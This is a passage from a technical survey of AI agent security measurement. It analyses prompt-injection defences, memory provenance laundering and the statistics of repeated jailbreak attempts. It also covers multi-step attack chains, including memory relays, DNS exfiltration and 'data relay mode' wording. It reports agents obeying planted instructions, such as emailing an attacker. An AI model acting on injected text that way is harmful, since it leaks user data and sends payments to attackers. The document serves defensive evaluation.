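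The policies may also be incomplete. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". Their extension checks the plan against such rules before anything runs, but it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

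Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a programming language and gave a machine-checked proof that the language tracks data correctly. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori can do such tasks only because its planner may "endorse" chosen untrusted data, which exempts that data from the usual check. Removing this ability blocks the attack, but it cut utility from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus.

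No proof about data tracking can show that the user was right to trust the file. More generally, *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) points out that attackers have found flaws even in provably secure systems.

### Tracking origin through memory

CaMeL tracks data within a task, but an attack through memory carries over from one task to another. Many agents use a model to summarize what happened in short notes, and the summary can omit where a claim came from. For example, a stranger's line about an audit address may become "the user copies contracts to the audit address". Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* and propose a memory system that prevents it.

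Their system stores each note with a record of its source, which the model cannot edit. The sources have a fixed order of authority, from unknown and external material at the bottom, through the user's history, to what the user has explicitly confirmed and the system's own settings. A claim in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among the claim's sources

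When the agent proposes a tool call, the system finds the notes that support the call's arguments and compares their authority with the risk of the action. External material is enough to justify reading, but sending, buying or changing a password requires the user's recorded confirmation. The note about the audit address would keep its external label for three weeks, so it could not justify sending a contract, even if the model had reworded it.

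When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, attacks succeeded in 93% of synthetic cases with no defence. A content filter cut this to 20% but had no effect on a harder set that used indirect wording. The new system let through no unauthorised high-risk actions. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the system refuses high-risk actions without a recorded confirmation, and the attacks had none. It shows that the software enforced the rule in these tests. Xu and colleagues say that it does not show universal robustness, and they exclude attackers who trick the user into confirming.

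Origin tracking is less certain when a system has to infer the source from the text. Such a system has error rates, which guarantees were supposed to make unnecessary. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that compares the contents of outgoing tool calls with text the agent has read. In one test, the gate blocked an attempt to delete mail permanently, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the next call went through. The gate also blocked steps in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs after a run how data moved through tools and memory. On 400 scenarios, it missed about 6.5% of the flows it should have found, and about 8% of those it reported were false.

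A system can also perfectly enforce a policy that it derived from the wrong text. Progent, a permission system, reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the agent may make. In long sessions, however, agent software replaces earlier conversation with a summary written by a model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, and every one entered the conversation as a message from the user.

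They had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks when the policy was fixed at the start of a session, compared with 68% when it was rewritten each time. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay the rent to, and an attacker's notice named a different bank account. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. Their solution is to authenticate what the user types and give the permission system only that text. With this fix, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs, although no successes in 40 independent runs would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7%.

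The fix cannot help if the user leaves the account number to a document. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that judges records by their text alone,

P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged one) ≤ d

where *d* measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of record apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If *d* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine invoices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The operator has to authenticate the document's source to do better.

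### A zero in the path model

The same path model can include both guarantees and probabilities. Removing a permission sets the probability of one transition to zero, as in the absorbing-chain example, where stopping writes to memory left only the direct route. The analyst can then estimate the remaining probabilities.

But a zero probability on one route helps only to the extent that the operator has identified the other routes. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a maintenance document told the agent to copy a value from a file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of names. The value was a harmless stand-in for a secret, and agents on both platforms tested copied it when the gate was not in place. Anyone who controlled that domain could have read it. An operator who had blocked outgoing email and considered the trifecta broken would have missed this route.

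Asking the user for approval does not reduce the probability of compromise to zero either. Willison worries that people who see constant requests start to approve everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged. As an invented example, suppose 30 malicious requests arrive in a year and a user wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 5%. The chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, even though nothing happens without approval.

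Retrying can expose an attacker, which weakens the claim that somebody will always find a 1% gap. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and the failures may reveal them early. Logging does little against someone who can practise on a private copy of the agent. Evidence on attackers who adapt to a defence is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

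### Why decisions still need estimates

David C writes that a system may be a poor use of language models if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Applying that advice requires some idea of how large the remaining risk is. Developers also need numbers to choose between designs, as Garby and colleagues did when they compared Randori's utility and resistance to attack with CaMeL's. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, replying to Verendel, disputes that health can be "correctly represented" by numbers but says many aspects of it are still useful to measure.

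An estimate can be rough and still settle a decision. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests a month, each worth $2 if completed, and strict policies cut the share it completes from 70% to 37.5%. The operator loses 325 completed tasks, worth $650. If the policies would prevent a compromise that costs $50,000, they are worth having when the monthly probability of that compromise is above

650 / 50,000 = 1.3%

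All these figures are invented except the completion rates, which are close to those in the banking tests. An operator who thinks the probability is between 5% and 50% should adopt the policies and doesn't need a better estimate. If the plausible range is 0.1% to 10%, the operator needs better evidence, and Verendel's complaint about missing validation matters a great deal.

If a compromise would instead cost $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.0013% a month, or about one in 77,000. To show that the risk was below that, testers would need about 230,000 independent trials, each equivalent to a month of real use, with no compromises. No operator can get that evidence, so the sensible choice is to remove the permission.

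## Whether repeated attempts are independent draws

An operator who leaves a risky permission in place has to turn a published success rate, which usually describes one attempt, into the risk from an attacker who makes fifty or a thousand. The obvious method treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same chance of success:

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR)^N

A hypothetical example shows how wrong it can be to treat repeated attempts as independent draws. Testers measure an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on each of two agents. A target is one combination of a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place to hide the instruction. Each attempt against agent A has a 2% chance of succeeding, whatever the target. Each attempt against agent B has a 20% chance of succeeding on a tenth of the targets and no chance on the rest. After 50 attempts on each target, attackers have succeeded at least once on about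 64% of the targets for agent A, but only 10% for agent B.

The formula holds only if all targets have the same rate and the attempts on each target are independent. If the attempts are independent but the rates differ, the formula always overestimates the chance of a break within N attempts. That chance rises less and less steeply as the rate per attempt goes up, so the extra breaks on vulnerable targets do not make up for the missing ones on resistant targets. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

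### A distribution of rates

To describe targets that differ, statisticians often give each one its own rate *p* and assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with density

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where *a* and *b* set the shape and B(a, b), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A target with rate *p* survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this by the density and integrating over *p* gives the share of all targets that survive. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), and

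ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For a single attempt, this equals a/(a + b), the ordinary ASR. At a given ASR, a smaller *a* means more targets have rates close to zero. The table compares four invented agents, all with an ASR of 2%.

| Rates across targets | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every target | 18% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Beta, *a* = 1, *b* = 49 | 17% | 51% | 67% | 95% |
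| Beta, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 4.9 | 11% | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| 20% on a tenth of targets, 0% on the rest | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the Beta model, the hazard at attempt *n* is a/(a + b + n − 1). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 4.9, it falls from 2% at the first attempt to 0.1% at the 96th because the more vulnerable targets drop out first, as the impatient agents did in the consistency study.

### Why many exponentials average to a power law

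Most of the evidence on repeated attempts concerns chat jailbreaks, where a user asks a model directly for harmful content. This evidence may not apply to agents that read planted text. The best-known jailbreak that uses repeated attempts is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. The attacker makes random changes to a harmful request, such as capitalizing some letters, and keeps trying until one version works.

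Once most requests had been broken, the share still unbroken after *k* attempts fell roughly as a power law, k^(−c), for most models. If *c* is 0.5, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut that share to a tenth of its value. This was puzzling because, if attempts are independent, the chance that a single request remains unbroken should fall exponentially, which is much faster.

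Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. After *k* attempts, nearly all targets with rates well above 1/k have broken and nearly all with rates well below 1/k have survived, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of targets with rates below 1/k. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to p^(c−1), that share is proportional to (1/k)^c, a power law. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *c* implies a density of that form near zero. In the Beta model, the exponent is *a*.

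In the Best-of-N data for 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attackers' failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate over requests followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. Attackers had succeeded against that model on every request within their budget, so its data lacked the very resistant requests that produce a power law.

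The exponential curves are weaker evidence of independence than they look. The usual estimator of ASR@k uses only the number of successes on each request, not their order, so it would give a nearly exponential curve even if the successes came in clusters. There is much stronger evidence that success rates differ greatly between requests.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

If the rates follow a known distribution, testers can predict the result of a long attack from a short one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make *n* attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the values of *a* and *b* that make those counts most likely. They then extend the observed curve with the fitted exponent:

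predicted ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

Suppose attackers break 60% of requests within 100 attempts and the fitted *a* is 0.4 (invented numbers). The predicted share broken within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the risk at 1,000 attempts, and the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about six at worst. A simpler method, which estimates each request's own success rate p and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points on average and never overestimated the risk. It assigns zero risk to a request that failed in all 100 attempts, but many such requests succeed in later attempts.

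The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text did better than random changes on the first attempt. By the 15th attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who chose defences using single-attempt results would have prioritised the attack that was less effective over many attempts.

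The fitted values describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so testers have to fit them again if any of these changes. Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts, as they do in STING. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would mark about 63% of unbreakable requests as broken within 1,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are real or come partly from incoherent replies that the judge counts as successes. Feng and colleagues' method predicts the judge's verdicts, which may differ from how often the model does harm.

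### Does the curve stay a power law?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. They consider attackers who add an optimised string of text to their own request. (They call this prompt injection, but nobody else's document is involved.) Their formula for the unbroken share after *k* attempts is

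constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe reply that any target approaches, and ν depends on how many targets come close to that limit. If some targets are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest targets have a real chance of failing, the exponential term eventually dominates and the remaining targets break quickly. With an optimised string added, the limit for Llama-3.2-3B was about 0.9, so its safest targets would have a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 attempts.

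Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a simpler reason a test may show this change. Any dataset has a hardest request. Once attackers have broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends only on that request, and the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. The exponential stage began later in larger subsets, as expected if dataset size causes the change. If the model caused it, adding requests should not keep delaying it.

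This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's attacks used random variation without an optimised string. A strong enough attack might leave no nearly safe targets, in which case the exponential stage would be real. Testing the optimised strings on datasets of several sizes could settle the question.

Biroli also disputes the power law. In his data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Doubling the number of attempts would cut the unbroken share by about 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an exponent of 2. In his model, the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely resistant targets than a Beta distribution does. He fitted his model to replies from two small Qwen models, using 100 random variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation. He then predicted the unbroken share after up to 10,000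 variations with one reply each. The fit used 30,000 replies per request, compared with the 100 attempts that Feng and colleagues used. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for the Beta model.

These were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the main attack added numerical noise inside the model, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial service. His main judge is a bigger problem, because in a human audit only 14% of the replies it flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge, his model still predicted better than the Beta model, but up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

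### Targets that never break

Requests like these may be unbreakable or only very resistant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found many of them when they tested jailbreaks against a published defence. Depending on the model, between 33 and 85 of the 100 requests survived 100 attempts. Under a Beta distribution every request breaks eventually, so testers who suspect otherwise can add a share *u* of unbreakable targets:

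ASR(N) = (1 − u) × (1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b))

The curve now levels off at 1 − *u*. If *u* is above zero, a plain power law overestimates what a patient attacker can achieve. Biroli's finding implies that a power law underestimates it, because his curve falls faster. A hundred attempts may not be enough to tell which correction applies. In the earlier table, the agent with *a* = 0.1 has lost 27% of its targets after 100 attempts and a total of 42% after 1,000. If the other 73% were unbreakable, the figure would stay at 27%.

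Zhang and colleagues' results for two defences of the same small model show how much the spread of success rates across requests can matter. One defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%, so the first looks about 20 times better when judged by success rate per attempt. After 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, attackers had succeeded on 12 requests against the first defence and 10 against the second. The formula that assumes the same success rate for every request predicts about 21 and 99.

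### Repeated attacks on agents

There is less evidence for agents, and nearly all of it is averages. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an extended version of AgentDojo. The five malicious goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

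If every case had a 57% chance of compromise per attempt, attackers would have succeeded in more than 80% of cases by the second attempt and practically 100% by the 25th. A case with even a 10% chance per attempt would remain uncompromised after 25 attempts only 7% of the time, so most of the cases that did probably had rates well below that. CAISI also found large differences between the five goals.

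Other figures come second-hand. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer benchmark. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the same-rate formula to each one-attempt figure.

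| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if all targets had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The observed rate is below the prediction in every row, as expected if targets differ in difficulty and attempts don't improve. The tests were too different to compare the models with one another. Opus 4.5 has figures for three numbers of attempts, enough to see roughly how its rate rises with more attempts. A Beta distribution that matches the results for 1 and 100 attempts gives about 28% for 10, which is too low. If 37% of targets were unbreakable and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success,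 the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as published. Three averages cannot prove that any target is unbreakable, but a curve that levels off fits them better than a single Beta distribution does.

For Opus 5, rounding could explain much of the gap. The published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, for which the same-rate formula predicts between 2.2% and 3.7% within 15 attempts. The published 2.0% can be at most 2.05%, which is just below that range, and sampling error could easily account for the remaining difference. The gap is clearer for Opus 4.8, where the formula predicts at least 6.5% after allowing for rounding.

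Even if the formula held for 15 attempts, it could fail badly for more. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If the published rates are averages over scenarios, a single weak scenario could produce both of the Opus 5 figures. Suppose one scenario has a 5.6% chance of failing per attempt and the other 27 have none. The average is then 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% within 15, and it cannot exceed one in 28, or 3.6%, however many attempts are made. If all 28 scenarios instead had a 0.2% chance per attempt, about 86% of them would break within 1,000 attempts. An operator facing a persistent attacker needs to know which case is closer to the truth but can't tell from the published averages.

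### Attempts that repeat and attempts that learn

So far, we have assumed that the attempts on each target are independent. This assumption fails if, for example, each attempt repeats the one before. Language models normally choose words partly at random, but when a setting called temperature is zero, they always pick the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one set of their 100 attempts had used a fixed text at temperature zero, so it was one attempt copied 100 times. They reran the experiment, and they suggest checking for this problem by counting how many different replies each target produced.

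Attempts can also be partly related. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on a summarising task with a tool call hidden in the text. The dispersion ratio was 1.24, meaning that the success counts varied 1.24 times as much as they would if the draws were independent and had equal success rates. At a success rate of about 50% per attempt, the estimated chance of success within ten attempts was 99.6% for an attacker who varied the text and 93.6% for one who sent the same text each time. This is only a first measurement, on one model and one type of task, but it suggests that an attacker is less likely to succeed with ten copies of one poisoned email than with ten different emails.

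An attacker who revises the injected text after each failure does better than one who draws at random. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran up to 64 attempts against agents that use a web browser, on 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used an existing injection, and the later ones were revised in response to the agent's behaviour. The table gives results for four of the seven models.

| Model | First attempt | Prediction for 64 attempts at the same rate | Observed within 64 attempts |
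|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

Differences between targets can only push the observed rate below the prediction. For GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, the observed rate was so far above the prediction that chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the first attempts succeeded on only five or six tasks. The later attempts must have been better than the first, either because the attacker used the agent's responses or because the program that wrote them may have been more skilled than whoever wrote the original injections. Comparing the later attempts with 64 new texts written by the same program without feedback would show how much the feedback helped.

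On Sonnet 5, even revised attacks fell far short of the prediction, so its weaknesses were probably concentrated in a minority of tasks. About nine in ten of the tasks on which attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 also saw successful attacks against all six other models, although the attacks were optimised separately for each model. Some tasks therefore seem easier to attack whatever the model, which is a further reason not to assume the same success rate for every target.

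### Counting successes target by target

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers publish records of individual attempts and failure rates at several attempt counts. For agents, the most useful record would list every attempt on every target in order, with many attempts per target, each in a new session.

Even a fairly small test of this kind could distinguish the two invented agents. Suppose testers make 20 attempts on each of 100 targets, and each agent fails about 40 times in total, so their ASRs are the same. Agent A's failures are spread over about 33 targets, almost never with more than three on any one. Agent B's failures are concentrated on about ten targets, with around four on each. The dispersion ratio is about 1 for agent A and 4.5 for agent B.

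The order of successes and failures would show whether the attempts are independent. If they are, a success on a given target is as likely at attempt 5 as at attempt 95. If successes become more common in later attempts, the attempts are improving, and if successes come in runs, something carries over from one attempt to the next. Testers have to check each target separately and continue after the first success, so that vulnerable targets do not drop out early and lower the combined success rate.

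Unbreakable targets are the most expensive to identify. A target that survives 100 attempts could still have up to a 3% chance of being compromised on each attempt, using a 95% upper bound. Testers need about 3,000 unsuccessful attempts on that one target to lower the bound to 0.1%. They can save money by running only as many attempts as an attacker could make before being noticed.

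## Whether the probabilities of the steps can be multiplied

A single attack on an agent has several steps, such as exposure, storage and the harmful action. A path model multiplies the probabilities of these steps to get the probability that the attack succeeds.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of the whole attack if testers measure each step only on the attacks that got through the earlier ones, as the AND rule for attack graphs requires. This is the chain rule of probability. If an assistant stores 40 of 100 poisoned emails and later acts on 10 of those 40, the rates are 40% and 25%. Their product is 10%, the correct overall rate, however strongly storage and action depend on each other.

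The rates for the steps often come from separate tests. One team measures how often agents store malicious text, while another writes malicious notes directly into an agent's memory and counts how often the agent acts on them. Multiplying their results is exact only if the steps are independent, meaning that the texts an agent stores are as likely to take effect as the texts it doesn't store would be if they were stored.

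The table shows two invented agents. Half of the attacker's emails look like a routine office rule and half contain a blunt order.

| Agent and wording | Stored | Acted on once in memory | Stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, office rule | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Agent A, blunt order | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Agent B, office rule | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Agent B, blunt order | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Testing each step separately, with both wordings used equally, would give a rate of 45% for each step on each agent. Multiplying the two rates would give about 20%, but the true rate for both steps together is 32.5% for agent A and 8% for agent B.

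When the dependence between steps is unknown, their separate success rates only give a range for the probability that every step succeeds. This probability is at most the lowest single success rate. It is at least one minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or zero if that is negative. For five steps with 90% success rates, the range is 50% to 90%, and multiplying the rates gives 59%. For five steps with 50% success rates, the range is 0% to 50%, and multiplying gives 3%.

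When success at one step is positively correlated with success at the next, as for agent A, multiplying the probabilities gives too low a result. When any one of several such correlated events is enough, as with the email assistant's two routes that shared a step, assuming independence gives too high a result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a chain of agents that can each give a wrong result under attack. Five agents, each with a 10% error rate, would have a 41% chance of at least one error if they were independent, but only 10% if they all failed on the same inputs. Since an attack graph usually contains steps of both kinds, an analyst who assumes independence throughout may not know whether the result is too high or too low.

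### Following a marker through memory

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique random code in every injected text and searched the agents' tool calls and tool results for it. Each run gets the furthest of four stages that the code reached:

1. *Exposed*: a tool result brings the code into an agent's context.
2. *Persisted*: an agent writes the code to memory.
3. *Relayed*: a second agent reads it from memory.
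4. *Executed*: the code appears in an outgoing tool call, such as a report sent to the attacker.

In the main relay test, one agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and another reads the summary and sends a report. The same model plays both parts. These are the results with no defence:

| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
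| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary ASR of 0% for the Claude models could have meant that they never saw the text, that the summary left it out, or that the second agent refused to act on it. The results for each stage rule out the first and third explanations. However, these results track only the code, so a summary that kept the instruction in other words would be counted as clean. They also don't show what a Claude model would do with a poisoned summary, because none received one in these runs.

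Wang has some evidence on whether the probabilities of the steps can be multiplied. It comes from tests in which the researchers placed the instruction in memory themselves, and from a smaller relay test that used poisoned PDF files and sometimes paired different models.

| Model reading the memory | How the instruction got there | Runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | Researchers placed it | 0 of 24 |
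| DeepSeek Chat v3 | DeepSeek wrote it, from a web page | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Researchers placed it | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini wrote it, from a PDF | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Researchers placed it | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini wrote it, from a PDF | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek wrote it, from a PDF | 3 of 3 |

The relay worked every time with DeepSeek, but multiplying the rates measured separately for its two steps would give a probability of zero. In those measurements, DeepSeek wrote the instruction to memory 100% of the time and acted on an instruction found there 0% of the time.

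Wang suggests that DeepSeek is more suspicious of stored records than of live tool results, but that can't explain the relay, where the second agent also reads the instruction from memory. The wording may matter more, since the researchers stored their own text, while the first agent in the relay stored its summary of a web page. Wang offers a similar explanation for GPT-4o-mini, which may have obeyed DeepSeek's notes because DeepSeek copies instructions word for word, and ignored its own notes because it paraphrases them. With three runs each, a split as complete as 0 of 3 against 3 of 3 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

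How well a defence works can also depend on the route. With DeepSeek, a keyword filter on memory writes stopped none of the attacks in the web-page relay but all six in the PDF relay.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. All runs used temperature zero and one type of task, so many are nearly identical. Wang also reports checking all 22 compromised runs in the text-based tests for false positives, such as a refusal that quotes the code, but the published results for those tests add up to 49 compromised runs. Even so, a change from 0 of 24 to 8 of 8 is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that a model has no fixed probability of acting on a stored instruction.

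### Text that the agent never reached

Exposure was certain in the web-page relay, but elsewhere it is often the step that fails. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with 20 scenarios, each a user request that an agent can complete by calling three tools in order. (ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls.) Rashidi put the attacker's instruction in the result of one of the first five tool calls and called the position of that call the instruction's depth. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and had at most five turns.

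The ASR fell from 60% at depth 1 to 0% at depths 4 and 5. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows what the ASR would have been if the agent had obeyed the text as often at every depth as it did at depth 1.

| Depth | Trials that reached the text, of 20 | Trials that obeyed it | Obeyed, given reached | ASR | ASR at a constant 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 60% | 60% |
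| 2 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

By this calculation, the agent stopping before it reached the text accounts for about 37 of the 40 percentage points lost between depths 1 and 2, and 57 of the 60 lost by depth 5. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings were scheduled that week. When the instruction was in the calendar, the agent obeyed it and emailed the attacker. When it was in the contact list, the second tool in the sequence, the agent read the calendar, answered the user and stopped.

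Rashidi calls this non-encounter and keeps the word resistance for trials in which the agent reached the text and did not obey. A non-encounter doesn't show how the model would respond to the text. The same agent might have reached it if a user had asked about meetings and also wanted the attendees' phone numbers. Depths 4 and 5 are an extreme case, because no task needed more than three tools and the agent could reach them only by making extra calls.

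Resistance may also increase with depth. Rashidi suggests that harmless results early in a task make the agent less open to a change of direction. The evidence is weak, because a difference as large as that between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would arise by chance about one time in six. The trials that reached the third tool also came from different tasks.

Rashidi points out that multiplying the encounter rate by the rate of obeying gives exactly the measured ASR. The chain rule guarantees this match (18/20 × 12/18 = 12/20), so it is not evidence that either rate would hold for other tasks.

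The decomposition is still useful because different things affect the two factors. At depth 1, the agent reached the instruction in 90% to 95% of trials, depending on the instruction's style. But it obeyed 28% of the plainly worded instructions it reached, and 79% of those with text stating that it was now in a "data relay mode".

It also corrects the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an ASR of 0% at every depth. In 9 of the 20 trials at depth 1, Haiku called no tools, so only 11 trials tested its resistance. The 95% upper bound on its rate of obeying is therefore about 24%, compared with 14% if all 20 had counted. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's ASR would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if every task forced it to use tools. The data don't support this prediction, because Haiku did not obey in any of the 11 trials.

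The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the 60% figure runs from 39% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but counting unread text as a failed attack is a problem with any model.

### SynChain's model of survival from task to task

Stored content has to get through more steps if an agent does several tasks before it takes effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCHAIN*, model how long malicious content survives in an agent's memory and saved files. Their attacker has tampered with the language model before deployment, so this is not indirect prompt injection, but an injected instruction would have to survive the same summarising and retrieval. The model has three states:

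- *Infected*: the agent retrieves the malicious content and carries it over to the next task.
- *Cleansed*: the agent has diluted, cut or ignored the content, and is behaving normally.
- *Failed*: the agent has crashed or stopped, which ends the chain of tasks.

Cleansed and failed are absorbing states, like the harmful action in the email assistant's chain. To succeed at task N, the attack has to stay infected through the first N − 1 tasks and then trigger:

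P(success at task N) = γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_(N−1) × η

Here γ (gamma) is the probability of staying infected through a given task, and η (eta) is the probability that the content triggers at the end. If γ is the same for every task, the product is η × γ^(N−1), which falls by the same proportion with each added task.

Zhang and colleagues measured success for chains of one to five tasks on three agent systems with no defence. The published averages match their results for one of three malicious goals, the theft of private data, and correspond to 90 runs per chain length. The last two columns are calculations that assume a constant γ, fitted in two ways.

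| Tasks in chain | Measured success | Share of the previous row | Constant γ fitted to chains 1 and 2 | Constant γ fitted to chains 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.89% | – | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 83.34% | 84% | 83.3% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 35.56% | 43% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 6.67% | 19% | 59.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.11% | 17% | 49.9% | 1.1% |

No constant γ comes close to fitting. Extrapolating from the two shortest chains gives 50% success after five tasks, but only one run in 90 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues call the exponential formula an analytical argument rather than a precise predictive model, and suggest that longer contexts and accumulating noise in memory would make success fall faster. Differences between runs can't explain the faster fall, because the most fragile content would disappear first and γ would then rise. Ordinary failures explain only a little of the drop, since the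 rate at which agents completed the user's tasks fell much more slowly, from 86.78% at two tasks to 58.89% at five.

The paper justifies its model on the grounds that the process "approximately satisfies the Markov property", meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. For these three states the property holds automatically. The model has no path back to infected from cleansed or failed, so an agent that is infected now can only have been infected after every earlier task. With a different γ for each task, the formula is the chain rule and can fit any falling curve. The assumptions that could be wrong are that γ is constant, which the data contradict, and that a cleansed agent never becomes infected again.

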